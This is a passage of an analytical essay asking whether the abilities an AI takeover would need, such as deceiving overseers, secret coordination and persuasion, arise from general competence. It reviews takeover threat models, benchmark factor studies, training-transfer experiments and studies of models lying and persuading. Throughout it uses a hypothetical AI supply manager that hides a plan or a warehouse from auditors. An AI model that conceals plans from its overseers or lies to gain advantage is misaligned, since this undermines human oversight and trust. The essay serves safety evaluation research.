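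Opposition also makes takeover a larger task. AI Impacts points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. An AI somewhat smarter than a person shouldn't expect to outdo a whole society by itself. It would need many copies working together, or money, allies and legal standing. Those are resources rather than abilities, and people can refuse to hand them over. But AI Impacts also guesses that AI systems will coordinate better than people do, and it offers its objections as gaps in the case for AI risk that somebody may be able to fill.

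### Long plans in an unpredictable world

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that AI's advantage shrinks as plans get longer. They expect AI to surpass people at many jobs whose results people can judge on their own merits, such as writing software or designing a bridge. They think it would have little advantage, if any, in setting strategy for a company or a country, where nobody can assess a plan with confidence until it has run its course. They therefore think an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

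Barak and Edelman's main reason is that the world is hard to predict. A sophisticated weather model is far better than a rule of thumb at forecasting tomorrow's weather, but its advantage shrinks for forecasts further ahead. They expect the advantage of elaborate strategies over simple ones to shrink in the same way. A chess program can sacrifice its queen because chess allows a limited number of replies and the program has worked through them, but a company's competitors can do things that nobody thought of.

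Barak and Edelman also say that an AI with long-term goals should be compared with people who have AI tools. In their thought experiment, one firm has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. If AI's main advantage is in short tasks, both firms have that advantage. The all-AI firm is ahead only if its strategy is much better, and they see little evidence that it would be.

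Barak and Edelman support this with data from Swedish army entrance tests. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors scored about 1.2 above. The chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If the ability to process information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average.

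One critic thought this was the weakest part of the essay. Leading a company takes long experience and several kinds of ability that are only loosely correlated, and boards don't always choose the best candidate. Executives' high pay might even suggest that differences in their ability matter a great deal. The Swedish figures also compare people only with other people, so they can't show how useful an ability far outside the human range would be.

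Long plans are also hard to learn through reinforcement learning. If every step carries some chance of a dead end, the chance of finishing and earning a reward falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a 1% chance of a dead end at each step, about 37% of 100-step attempts would succeed, but only about 4 in 100,000 attempts of 1,000 steps. In the real world, an AI also can't return to an earlier position and try another move, as it can in chess.

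Barak and Edelman doubted that learning on the job would make up for this. They estimated that a worker takes in about two million tokens (words or pieces of words) a year, while future AI systems would train on around a trillion. Many of an AI's basic abilities would therefore be fixed before it started work. Greenblatt's example of the unfamiliar program suggests that a year's reading is the wrong comparison, since a model can process a lot of text in an hour. But an AI can't speed up outside events, so it would still have to wait years to see how a ten-year strategy turned out.

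When Barak and Edelman wrote, reinforcement learning had had little success outside games and other simple settings. It has since succeeded more widely, and Patel guesses that it now takes up close to half of the computing used to train some models. But most of the progress has come on tasks with checkable results, so it doesn't show that an AI can learn to carry out plans that last for years. A critic of the essay argued that an AI can learn about long-term matters without practising them. Language models learn by predicting the next word, yet they have picked up a reasonable understanding of how events unfold over much longer periods.

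Two readers raised other objections to the argument. One pointed out that an AI needs only a single long plan that gives it a decisive advantage, so showing that most such plans fail isn't enough. The other objected to counting science as short-term work. For example, the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman turned the outline into a proof.

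Even if Barak and Edelman are right about strategy, a takeover might not need a brilliant strategy. They expect AI to surpass people at hacking, and an AI plotting a takeover could break into one system after another as opportunities arose. They hope that people with AI tools will build systems secure enough to keep it out, but that depends on the tools being trustworthy. If their argument is right, skill at long-term planning is less useful than people imagine, which would limit an AI however it acquired the skill. That wouldn't show that an AI has to learn the skill separately.

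### Why evaluators test abilities one at a time

Uuk and colleagues' eight headings are one of several lists of dangerous properties. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* named six "cognitive superpowers", including hacking, social manipulation and strategic planning. Toby Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), among them deception, political strategy and long-horizon planning. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets separate thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Two abilities closer to the ones in dispute here, deliberately underperforming on tests and undermining safeguards, are in a group for further research.

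Evaluators have practical reasons to assess these abilities separately. A test of hacking needs computers to attack, while a test of persuasion needs people to persuade. The precautions differ too, since a company can restrict access to a model that is good at hacking without restricting one that is good at planning. A single ability may also be dangerous without the others, because a criminal who already has a plan, accomplices and patience may need only an AI that can break into a bank's computers.

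None of these reasons depends on the abilities being separate inside the model. The supply manager's employer might test it separately on forecasting and negotiation, yet the same skill at reading a situation might account for both scores. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the scores rise and fall together across many models, or whether training on one task improves performance on the other.

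### The odds of having every ability at once

An AI is much more likely to have all the abilities a takeover needs if those abilities tend to come together. Suppose that a takeover requires deception, secret coordination and patience, and that an evaluator gives a future AI a 50% chance of having each one to the necessary degree. If the three are independent, the chance that the AI has them all is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If any AI that has one has all three, the chance is 50%. An evaluator who thought the two cases equally likely would average them and put the chance at about 31%.

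| Abilities needed | Chance of having each | Chance of having all, if independent | Chance of having all, if they rise and fall together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 8 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| 3 | 90% | 72.9% | 90% |

Independence matters most when a takeover needs many abilities and the AI may well lack any one of them. It matters less as AI improves. Once an AI has a 90% chance of having each of three abilities, its chance of having all three is 90% if they always occur together and about 73% if they are independent. So independence may only delay the point at which an AI has the full set.

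The two assumptions also change what an evaluator learns from a test. Suppose a test shows that the AI is good enough at deception. The chance that it also has the other two abilities is 25% if the abilities are independent, and 100% if they rise and fall together.

The chance of a successful takeover would be lower than these chances of having the abilities, because the AI would also need the motive and the opportunity. The calculation also assumes that a takeover needs all three abilities, but an AI that already controlled an army might have less need of secrecy, and one that moved fast enough might not need patience. If any two of the three were enough, the chance of having at least two would be 50% whether or not the abilities were independent.

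## How could one tell a separate ability from a redirected one?

Researchers have three ways to find out whether the abilities a takeover requires come with general competence. They can compare many models to see whether those better at useful work are also better at deception, for example. They can train a model on one kind of task and test it on another. They can also measure how much training it takes to bring out an ability.

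Suppose the supply manager's employer wants to know whether the manager could hide a plan from an auditor. If concealment is redirected competence, AI models that forecast and negotiate well should also conceal well, even if nobody trained them to. Further training in supply work should make the manager a better liar, and if the employer asks it to lie as a test, it should do well at once or after a few hundred examples. If concealment is a distinct skill, how well a model handles logistics should be a poor guide to how well it conceals. Further training in supply work should make little difference, and the manager should need long practice in concealment itself, as AI models did in programming.

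Each test has to measure capability rather than propensity, so researchers have to ask the models to deceive them.

### A model with one general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general ability influenced all the scores. Psychologists have since used statistics to separate what tests have in common from what is peculiar to each. Researchers now apply the same statistics to language models' scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI). The method doesn't assume that models think like people, and *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes the analogy with human testing as mathematical rather than cognitive.

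The simplest version is:

score on ability *j* = loading of *j* × general factor + specific part

The general factor is a single number for each model. The loading is how strongly ability *j* varies with that number. The specific part is everything else that affects the score, including special training and measurement error. Researchers usually standardise the scores and the factor to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across the models. If the specific parts are uncorrelated with the general factor and with one another, the correlation between two abilities equals the product of their loadings. The square of an ability's loading is the share of its variance that the general factor explains.

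Suppose that programming has a loading of 0.9, negotiation 0.8 and concealment 0.4. These numbers are invented, but they show what a partly separate ability would look like:

- Programming and negotiation would have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.
- Programming and concealment would have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.
- Negotiation and concealment would have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

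The general factor would explain 81% of the variance in programming but only 16% of the variance in concealment. A model two standard deviations above average on the general factor would have an expected score 1.8 standard deviations above average in programming and 0.8 above average in concealment. If the scores follow a bell curve, this model still has about a 19% chance of being worse than average at concealment, and almost no chance of being worse than average at programming.

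A low loading doesn't always mean that an ability is separate. If the test of concealment is short or badly designed, much of the unexplained 84% may be measurement error. And if all the models conceal about equally well, there is hardly any variation for the general factor to explain.

A high loading doesn't prove that one ability produces all the scores, either. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes the general factor, a statistical regularity, from general intelligence as a cause. Psychologists have known since 1916 that the factor can arise without that cause. If each test draws on many small skills, and the tests share some of them, their scores will correlate. For the employer, shared skills might be as worrying as a single general ability, because concealment could draw on the same ones as negotiation.

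### What factor studies have found

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge, after removing near-duplicates from an initial 3,862 in a public repository. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human ability. The tests' loadings on the general factor ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. They had also expected to find four narrower groups of abilities, but found only one, which combined reading and knowledge.

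They also explain why the general factor may look so strong. Half of the tests had more than 500 questions, and long tests give more consistent results. Among the six shorter tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also fairly similar, and none covered spatial ability.

Other studies have mostly found a strong general factor too. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured general ability to find out which AI safety tests merely track it. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. Krakauer used the same method to follow the general factor over time. So did *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used factor analysis on a larger sample of recent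 models.

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Variance explained by the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | 65.6% |
| Ren and colleagues | 27 before chat training, 26 after | 12 | Principal components | 78.3% before, 70.8% after |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | Principal components, with estimates for missing scores | About half |
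| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable because they depend on which tests and models were used. Five similar tests will usually have more in common than a few dozen varied ones. An earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors instead of one: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. But it covered only 29 models, and the three factors overlapped. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling.

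The general factor may also be weakening. Krakauer found that it explained 92% of the variance on four tests among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 on, when developers began to specialise in reasoning. The later group contains only four models, and Krakauer says the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

He also removes the general factor from the five-test data and finds that the leftover parts of the scores are mostly negatively correlated, averaging −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. But because the five tests have almost equal weights, each model's leftovers must nearly cancel out, which alone would produce an average of about −0.25. The positive correlations that remain are more informative. They link hard mathematics with hard science questions, and simple arithmetic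 problems with short programming tasks.

None of these studies tested deceiving an overseer, coordinating in secret or waiting for an opportunity. Ren and colleagues came closest, by comparing safety tests with their measure of general ability. Scores on a test of whether models recognise moral considerations correlated strongly with general ability (0.82). But more capable chat models did worse on a test of sycophancy, the habit of repeating whatever answer the user prefers (a correlation of −0.67). Sycophancy is a propensity, so this result isn't evidence of a separate ability.

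The results on calibration are more relevant. A well-calibrated model that is 70% confident in its answers is right about 70% of the time. An AI plotting against its employer would need a similar skill to judge whether a lie was likely to be believed. Among chat models, one measure of calibration had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy, while another, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96. The Brier score depends on how often a model is right as well as on how well it knows its chance of being right, so it mostly tracks accuracy. Similarly, if a test of deception mainly measures fluent writing and knowledge of the subject, deception will appear to follow general ability even if the skill of misleading someone does not.

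### Uneven abilities

A strong general factor is compatible with a very uneven set of abilities. In the Google DeepMind paper *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure the unevenness. For each task, they calculate how many standard deviations the model's score is above or below the average human score, using the standard deviation of the human scores. They cap this number at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one extreme result can't dominate. The model's jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these capped numbers across tasks. An index of 0 means that the model's lead over people, or its deficit, is the same on every task.

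Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with competition mathematics and visual puzzles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above people at mathematics and 1.02 below them at the puzzles. With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the scores, or 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was above people on both, by 2.29 and 0.47, lowering the index to 0.91. This example is not a finding about AI in general, and they leave proper estimates for later research. The comparison groups also differ, since the people who set the standard in mathematics were experts.

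Both scores rose from one Gemini model to the next, as a general factor would predict, but the newer model was still much further ahead of people at mathematics than at puzzles. Factor studies compare models with one another, whereas jaggedness is about how a model's abilities compare with people's. Concealment could have a loading of 0.9 on the general factor even if every existing model were very bad at it, as long as the better models were slightly less bad. The employer therefore also needs to know how the supply manager compares with the auditor.

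Developers may not smooth out this unevenness soon. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, gives several reasons, two of which apply to takeover. First, some work depends on information that is hard to give a model. A colleague of hers who manages research finances has to know which official documents are out of date and whom to ask for an exception. An AI plotting inside a company would need similar knowledge. Second, AI does worse when people try to make it fail, as overseers would if they suspected a plot. These are reasons to expect a lag in such work, but they don't measure it, and Toner thinks the lag could last even if AI eventually surpasses people at most things.

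### When the common factor is money

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could each produce the general factor. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds.

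Suppose, for example, that programming and mathematics are entirely separate abilities, so training a model in one never helps with the other. Every company divides its budget equally between them, so the companies with the most money build the best models for both. If differences in budget account for 81% of the variance in each ability, the two will have a correlation of 0.81, and a researcher will find a general factor on which each has a loading of 0.9, even though that factor is only the size of the budget.

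In this imaginary industry, no company pays to improve concealment, so its loading is zero. A model could become superb at programming and mathematics without getting any better at concealment. If a single ability lay behind all three, concealment would improve along with the others. Testing only programming and mathematics wouldn't distinguish the two cases, and most benchmarks measure things that developers want to improve.

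The problem is worse when comparing models from different years, because newer models have had more money, data and computing power and so are better at nearly everything. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warned that benchmarks covering many years will tend to agree. Almost any test would rank a model from 2019 below one from 2025. Krakauer tried to correct for this by removing the average improvement over time from each score. On his five tests, the general factor then explained 77% of the variance instead of 90%, so it isn't only the result of progress over time. But his correction doesn't remove differences in resources between companies at the same time, which can also make one company's models better than another's at everything.

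There is some evidence for the contingent world. Beyond the general factor, Epoch AI found a weak second component associated with higher scores on computer-use and office tasks and lower scores on vision and very hard mathematics. Several of Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it, which is why the analysis is called "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on making Claude good at programming and other multi-step work, and this did not make it exceptional at advanced mathematics. But the second component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI calls it weak evidence. The organisation also suggests that developers' spending on specialised training data may be a better clue, though they might buy such data even if skills carried over well.

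Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that nobody has trained them to do, and checking whether the scores follow the general factor, but outsiders don't know what is in the training data. Deception is especially hard to test this way, because developers try to train models not to deceive but may also reward deception by accident. Advanced models might do badly on a test of deception because of their honesty training, or do well because of practice that nobody intended to give them.

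### Does training carry over?

Training experiments largely avoid this problem, because the researchers decide what to change. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a public model that had been through pre-training but not the later stages. They trained copies of it on mathematics alone, one by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers, and others by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, here from a larger model.

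| Test | Original model | Reinforcement learning | Imitating detailed solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| Planning | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| Programming | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| Questions about a conversation | 10.0% | 28.2% | 1.7% |
| Following instructions | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

Both methods made the model much better at mathematics, but only reinforcement learning improved or preserved its performance on all the other tests shown here. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal activity less, which may be why it did less damage. They also examined more than 20 existing models that were strong at mathematics and found that, for most of them, the gains did not carry over to other fields. So transfer depends on how developers train a model as well as on what they train it to do.

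Some of the improvement may be in presenting answers rather than finding them. A model fresh from pre-training often fails to give its answer in the form a test requires. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), rewards rose sharply at the start of training because the models were learning the answer format. But in *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on code made one such model's output so rigid that researchers had trouble extracting its answers to other questions. The jump in the planning score from 10.7% to 65.4% may therefore overstate how much the model's planning improved.

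Transfer can also work in only one direction. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), training on mathematics helped in every other field tested, while training on database queries made the model slightly worse at mathematics. The paper compares guaranteed minimum accuracies rather than ordinary test scores. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, training on mathematics helped with puzzles but often hurt programming. The small model in *REASONING GYM* improved by 21.8% at algebra after training on games, although it never became good at the games. These results fit neither the view that every kind of training improves one general ability nor the view that every skill is separate.

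*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that models improved at mathematics, programming and science when trained in other fields, but improved at logic puzzles, simulations and work with tables mainly when trained on those same tasks. The second group is less common in pre-training data. Perhaps training in one field helps most with skills that a model has already partly learned from human text. If so, ordinary training might improve an AI's ability to deceive a customer, since people have written a great deal about lying to one another. It might do less for the AI's ability to deceive an overseer who can read its logs, since no human liar has faced quite that situation.

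The result closest to the supply manager's case comes from Surge AI, a company that sells training data. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, mention earlier work in which their group trained a model on long office tasks that involved several tools and no software engineering. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. This supports the idea that practice at one kind of long task helps with others. But SWE-Bench Pro doesn't test whether a model can deceive someone who is looking for signs of lying, as an auditor would be.

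To settle the dispute, researchers would have to run the same kind of experiment with a skill that a takeover needs. They could test how well a model hides a side project from an investigator who adapts, train it on supply management, and then test it again. If the redirected-competence view is right, the model should get better at hiding the project. Researchers would also need to check that the training hadn't rewarded concealment, such as reports that covered up a late shipment.

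### How little training is enough

In their main experiment, Mehta and colleagues gave a large public model, Kimi K2.7 Code, about one pass of reinforcement learning over 1,700 programming tasks. They trained a small set of added weights and left the model's own weights unchanged. The model's score on DeepSWE, a test of adding features to existing software, rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. On SWE-Marathon, where a single task might take a human expert up to 400 hours, it completed 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1. None of the training tasks were that long. These results come from single runs, and Surge AI has an interest in showing that its data works.

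The original model's failures explain how so little training could help. On DeepSWE, the typical failed attempt passed 86% of the checks on the feature it had to add. The model had usually dropped a requirement, tested only the cases it had already handled, or relied on an unchecked assumption. After training, it avoided these mistakes on the tasks it newly solved. Mehta and colleagues conclude that it already had most of the knowledge and had learned how to finish the job. This is some evidence against the hope that sloppiness would spoil an AI conspiracy, because at least in software, a modest amount of training removed some of the sloppiness, and the benefit extended to much longer tasks.

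But the model already had to get some things right, because reinforcement learning can't teach it much if every attempt simply fails. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time and makes eight attempts, each graded pass or fail. There is a 66% chance that all eight get the same result, nearly always failure, in which case the model learns nothing from them. If it succeeds one time in a thousand, the chance is about 99%. Mehta and colleagues reduced this problem by giving partial credit. Someone training a model to conceal a plan would similarly need it to succeed occasionally, or need a way to reward near successes.

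Researchers can look for those occasional successes before any training begins. Mehta and colleagues cite an argument by Yue and others that much of the gain from this kind of reinforcement learning comes from making a model reliably give answers it could already give sometimes. If a model asked to mislead an auditor succeeds in 3 attempts out of 100, and a little training makes it succeed in most attempts, the training has probably brought out an ability the model already had. If the model never succeeds in thousands of attempts before training, the training has probably taught it something new. Until it is trained, though, even the model with 3 successes in 100 would be bad at deceiving auditors, because an auditor who catches its first lie is unlikely to let it keep trying.

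A model that learns quickly could also acquire a separate skill from a small amount of training. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that no intelligence is truly general and that researchers should measure how fast a system learns new tasks. Researchers could allow for learning speed by giving the same training in concealment to models of different general ability. If a strong model needed 200 examples to reach a given standard and a weak one needed 20,000, general competence would account for much of the strong model's ability to learn concealment, even if neither model could conceal anything at the start.

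## Does skill at deception come with general ability?

Deceiving people can mean telling one useful lie, as the supply manager might by telling a customer that a late shipment has already left port. It can mean persuading a stranger, such as talking a new supplier into a bad contract. It can also mean keeping up a false picture in front of people who investigate, such as hiding a warehouse from the company's auditors for a year. Models can already lie and persuade well, apparently without much special training for either. We have far less evidence about whether they can hide something from investigators, the skill a takeover would most depend on.

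### One useful lie

Hagendorff (2023), in *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave ten models a simple problem. A burglar asks which of two rooms contains an expensive item, and the model, which has been told to prevent the theft, must point to one. In another version, the model puts a misleading label on one of two boxes. Hagendorff wrote the tasks from scratch so that models couldn't have memorised the answers, and used GPT-4 to produce 120 variants of each. GPT-4 gave the deceptive answer 99.16% of the time on average. GPT-2 XL, a much older and smaller model, did no better than guessing.

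In the harder tasks the burglar expects a trick, so the model should point to the room that contains the expensive item, to make the burglar look in the other one. GPT-4 did this only 11.67% of the time with rooms and 62.08% with boxes. When Hagendorff told it to think step by step about what everyone involved believed and intended, those rates rose to 70% and 72.92%.

In a separate test, GPT-4 predicted with more than 95% accuracy where a forewarned person would look. It seems to have had the knowledge for the harder tasks but often failed to use it. Telling it to reason, with no training in deception, brought out much of the missing ability, as the redirected-competence view would predict. The same instruction did not help the weaker model then behind ChatGPT, which stayed below 6%.

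GPT-4 is long out of date, and the prompt made the tasks easier by describing everything the burglar knew and offering two possible answers. The model had to recognise which lie would work, but it didn't have to invent a convincing one.

The more general skill of tracking what other people believe, which psychologists call theory of mind, also seems to improve as models grow. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, the two best models, which were among the largest, did about as well as adults on most questions about several layers of belief, such as what one person thinks another person thinks a third believes. Smaller models did worse, but so did Google's PaLM, which differed from Flan-PaLM, one of the two best, only in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may therefore have brought out an ability that came from size.

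Tests of this kind can overstate a model's ability. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a puzzle in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent and found that GPT-3.5 tended to answer as if the person would still believe the label. Later researchers found that many such errors disappeared when the prompt stated that people can see through a transparent bag. The model could reason about beliefs but had missed an obvious fact about the bag. The supply manager might similarly understand that auditors form beliefs from records but forget that they can also look through the warehouse window.

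In Hagendorff's main tasks, the instructions made deception the right answer. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, tested 18 models without asking any of them to deceive, and preregistered their hypotheses and methods. In the main game, the model chose A or B and then sent a message about its choice to another player, who had yet to choose. The game was zero-sum, so a false message could help the model. Taylor and Bergen compared this with a game in which nobody could win points, and with one in which the other player had already chosen, so that the message could make no difference.

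Every model misstated its choice at least some of the time. Eleven did so significantly more often when there were points to win than when there were none, and the same eleven did so more often when the message could still influence the other player. But only four lied significantly more than they did in a game where both players could win by cooperating.

Taylor and Bergen measured how much each model's rate of false messages rose when lying could help, and compared that rise with the model's scores on two reasoning tests. Models with higher scores tended to show a larger rise. Four of the six correlations were between 0.53 and 0.59, and the other two were also positive. These estimates are imprecise because the comparison covered only 17 models. For a correlation of 0.57, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.8.

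Two of the models also had versions with extra training in reasoning, and both lied much more in the competitive game than their ordinary counterparts. Size made no clear difference among Google's Gemma 3 models, which vary in little else. Taylor and Bergen therefore suspect that the later stages of training matter more than size. If training in reasoning makes models more likely to lie when lying is to their advantage, that would be a kind of transfer from reasoning to deception, though nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the training contained.

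These results mix the ability to deceive with the willingness to do it. A better reasoner may be quicker to notice that lying would help it, or it may be more willing to lie. When the prompt added that lying is morally wrong, GPT-4 Turbo stopped lying altogether, though the added sentence can't have removed its ability to lie. Taylor and Bergen also counted a lie whenever the message and the choice differed, whether or not anyone would have believed the message.

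In social deduction games such as Mafia, a hidden culprit tries to avoid discovery by the other players, so the culprit's lies have to be believed. Taylor and Bergen cite a 2023 study by O'Gara in which more capable models deceived more effectively in a game of this kind. The other players were also language models, which may be easier or harder to deceive than people.

### Who supplied the goal?

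Researchers testing whether a model can lie usually have to give it a reason to. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, a preprint by an independent researcher, argues that people read too much into the results. He compares the model to someone who is handed a misleading script and told to read it aloud in a particular situation. The listener may come away with a false belief, but the scriptwriter planned the deception. Hagendorff's prompts likewise state what the burglar knows and give the model a goal that it can achieve only by deception. GPT-4's answers therefore show that it could choose a deceptive act, but not that it would adopt a deceptive goal by itself.

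Some tests encourage deception even more. *DeceptionBench*, by Huang, Sun and colleagues, contains 150 scenarios from business, healthcare, education and other fields, each with a motive for deception. In one kind, a salesperson has to decide whether to hide a product's defect to increase sales. Some prompts add a reward or a threat. In the longest version of the test, a second AI keeps rewriting the prompt until the model deceives or the exchange reaches a set limit. Deception after repeated pressure is weak evidence of what the model would do unprompted.

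This is a good objection to citing such tests as proof that models want to deceive people. It is much weaker here, because the dispute over special skills is about what models can do, not where the goal comes from.

Shkolnikov makes another point that does bear on capability. A machine may say something false for reasons unrelated to the effect on the listener. He imagines a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it trades and denies it. These denials look like a cover-up, but they involve no skill at deception, because they don't depend on what the machine did or on what the user would believe.

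Researchers can guard against this mistake by checking whether a model lies more when a lie would help it, as Taylor and Bergen did. Shkolnikov also ran his own experiments on two families of public models. Some behaviour that looked deceptive had other causes, but in other cases, changing what the listener knew changed how strongly the model favoured a misleading answer. A model that adjusts its answers in this way has at least part of the skill that the supply manager would need with an auditor.

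### Persuading a stranger

An AI that wanted power would probably need to persuade people to help it, though persuasion doesn't have to involve lying. Researchers have directly compared how general and specialised training affect this skill.

If larger models are steadily more persuasive without any training in persuasion, the skill probably comes with general ability, as the redirected-competence view holds. If size hardly matters but training in persuasion makes a big difference, general training doesn't fully teach the skill, as the distinct-skills view predicts.

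In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured both effects with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with one of 19 models that was trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the participants' final ratings with those of a control group. To isolate the effect of size, they also gave public models of very different sizes the same training in conversation.

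| Change | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing in pre-training, all models | 1.59 |
| Ten times the computing in pre-training, models with the same conversation training | 1.83 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply, public models | 2.32 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply, leading commercial models | 0.63 |
| Training on about 9,000 successful conversations | 0.26 (could be chance) |
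| A prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt to persuade | 2.29 |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 compared with GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.50 |

Both general and specialised improvements made models more persuasive. For the public models, using a second model to pick replies helped about as much as an 18-fold increase in computing. It raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far more expensive model. This is the best evidence in the study for the distinct-skills view, because a cheap addition aimed only at persuasion made up for a large difference in general ability.

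At each turn, the Llama model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The Llama model could already write persuasive replies, and the method only added a good way of recognising them. The writing skill came with general ability, but the judgement about which reply would work came from a large record of how people had reacted. An AI that wanted to fool its own auditors would be unlikely to have a record like that.

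The same method helped leading commercial models much less. Perhaps their general training had already given them most of what the second model could add. Or, as Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, these models' replies may be so similar that there is less to choose from.

The largest gain in the table is hard to count as evidence for either view. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the difference came from later training. OpenAI hasn't published its methods. It may have improved the model's general usefulness, with persuasion as a side effect, or rewarded something closer to persuasion itself. Either way, the gain was bigger than the 3.19 points that the researchers' trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing, so size is an imperfect measure of general ability.

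Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Differences in the number of checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions. The most persuasive models also became less accurate when the researchers told them to rely on facts. Only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under the others. But the false claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded, since a large Llama model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up. The study therefore measured the ability to argue quickly with a lot of information more than the ability to deceive.

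By 2026, commercial models were more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. AI still changed people's views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 8.2 points more than ordinary participants. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm.

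The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Afterwards the debaters wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement was too small to rule out chance. The AI had been writing 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

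This is good evidence for the redirected-competence view. The models were general commercial products, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the researchers prompted them to argue with facts. Their lead came from quickly recalling and writing down relevant information, an ability that also makes them useful at ordinary work. Even at human speed, they matched coached debaters who were among the best in the world. Nobody had to build a specialist persuader to get this result, though developers may have trained some persuasiveness into the models unintentionally.

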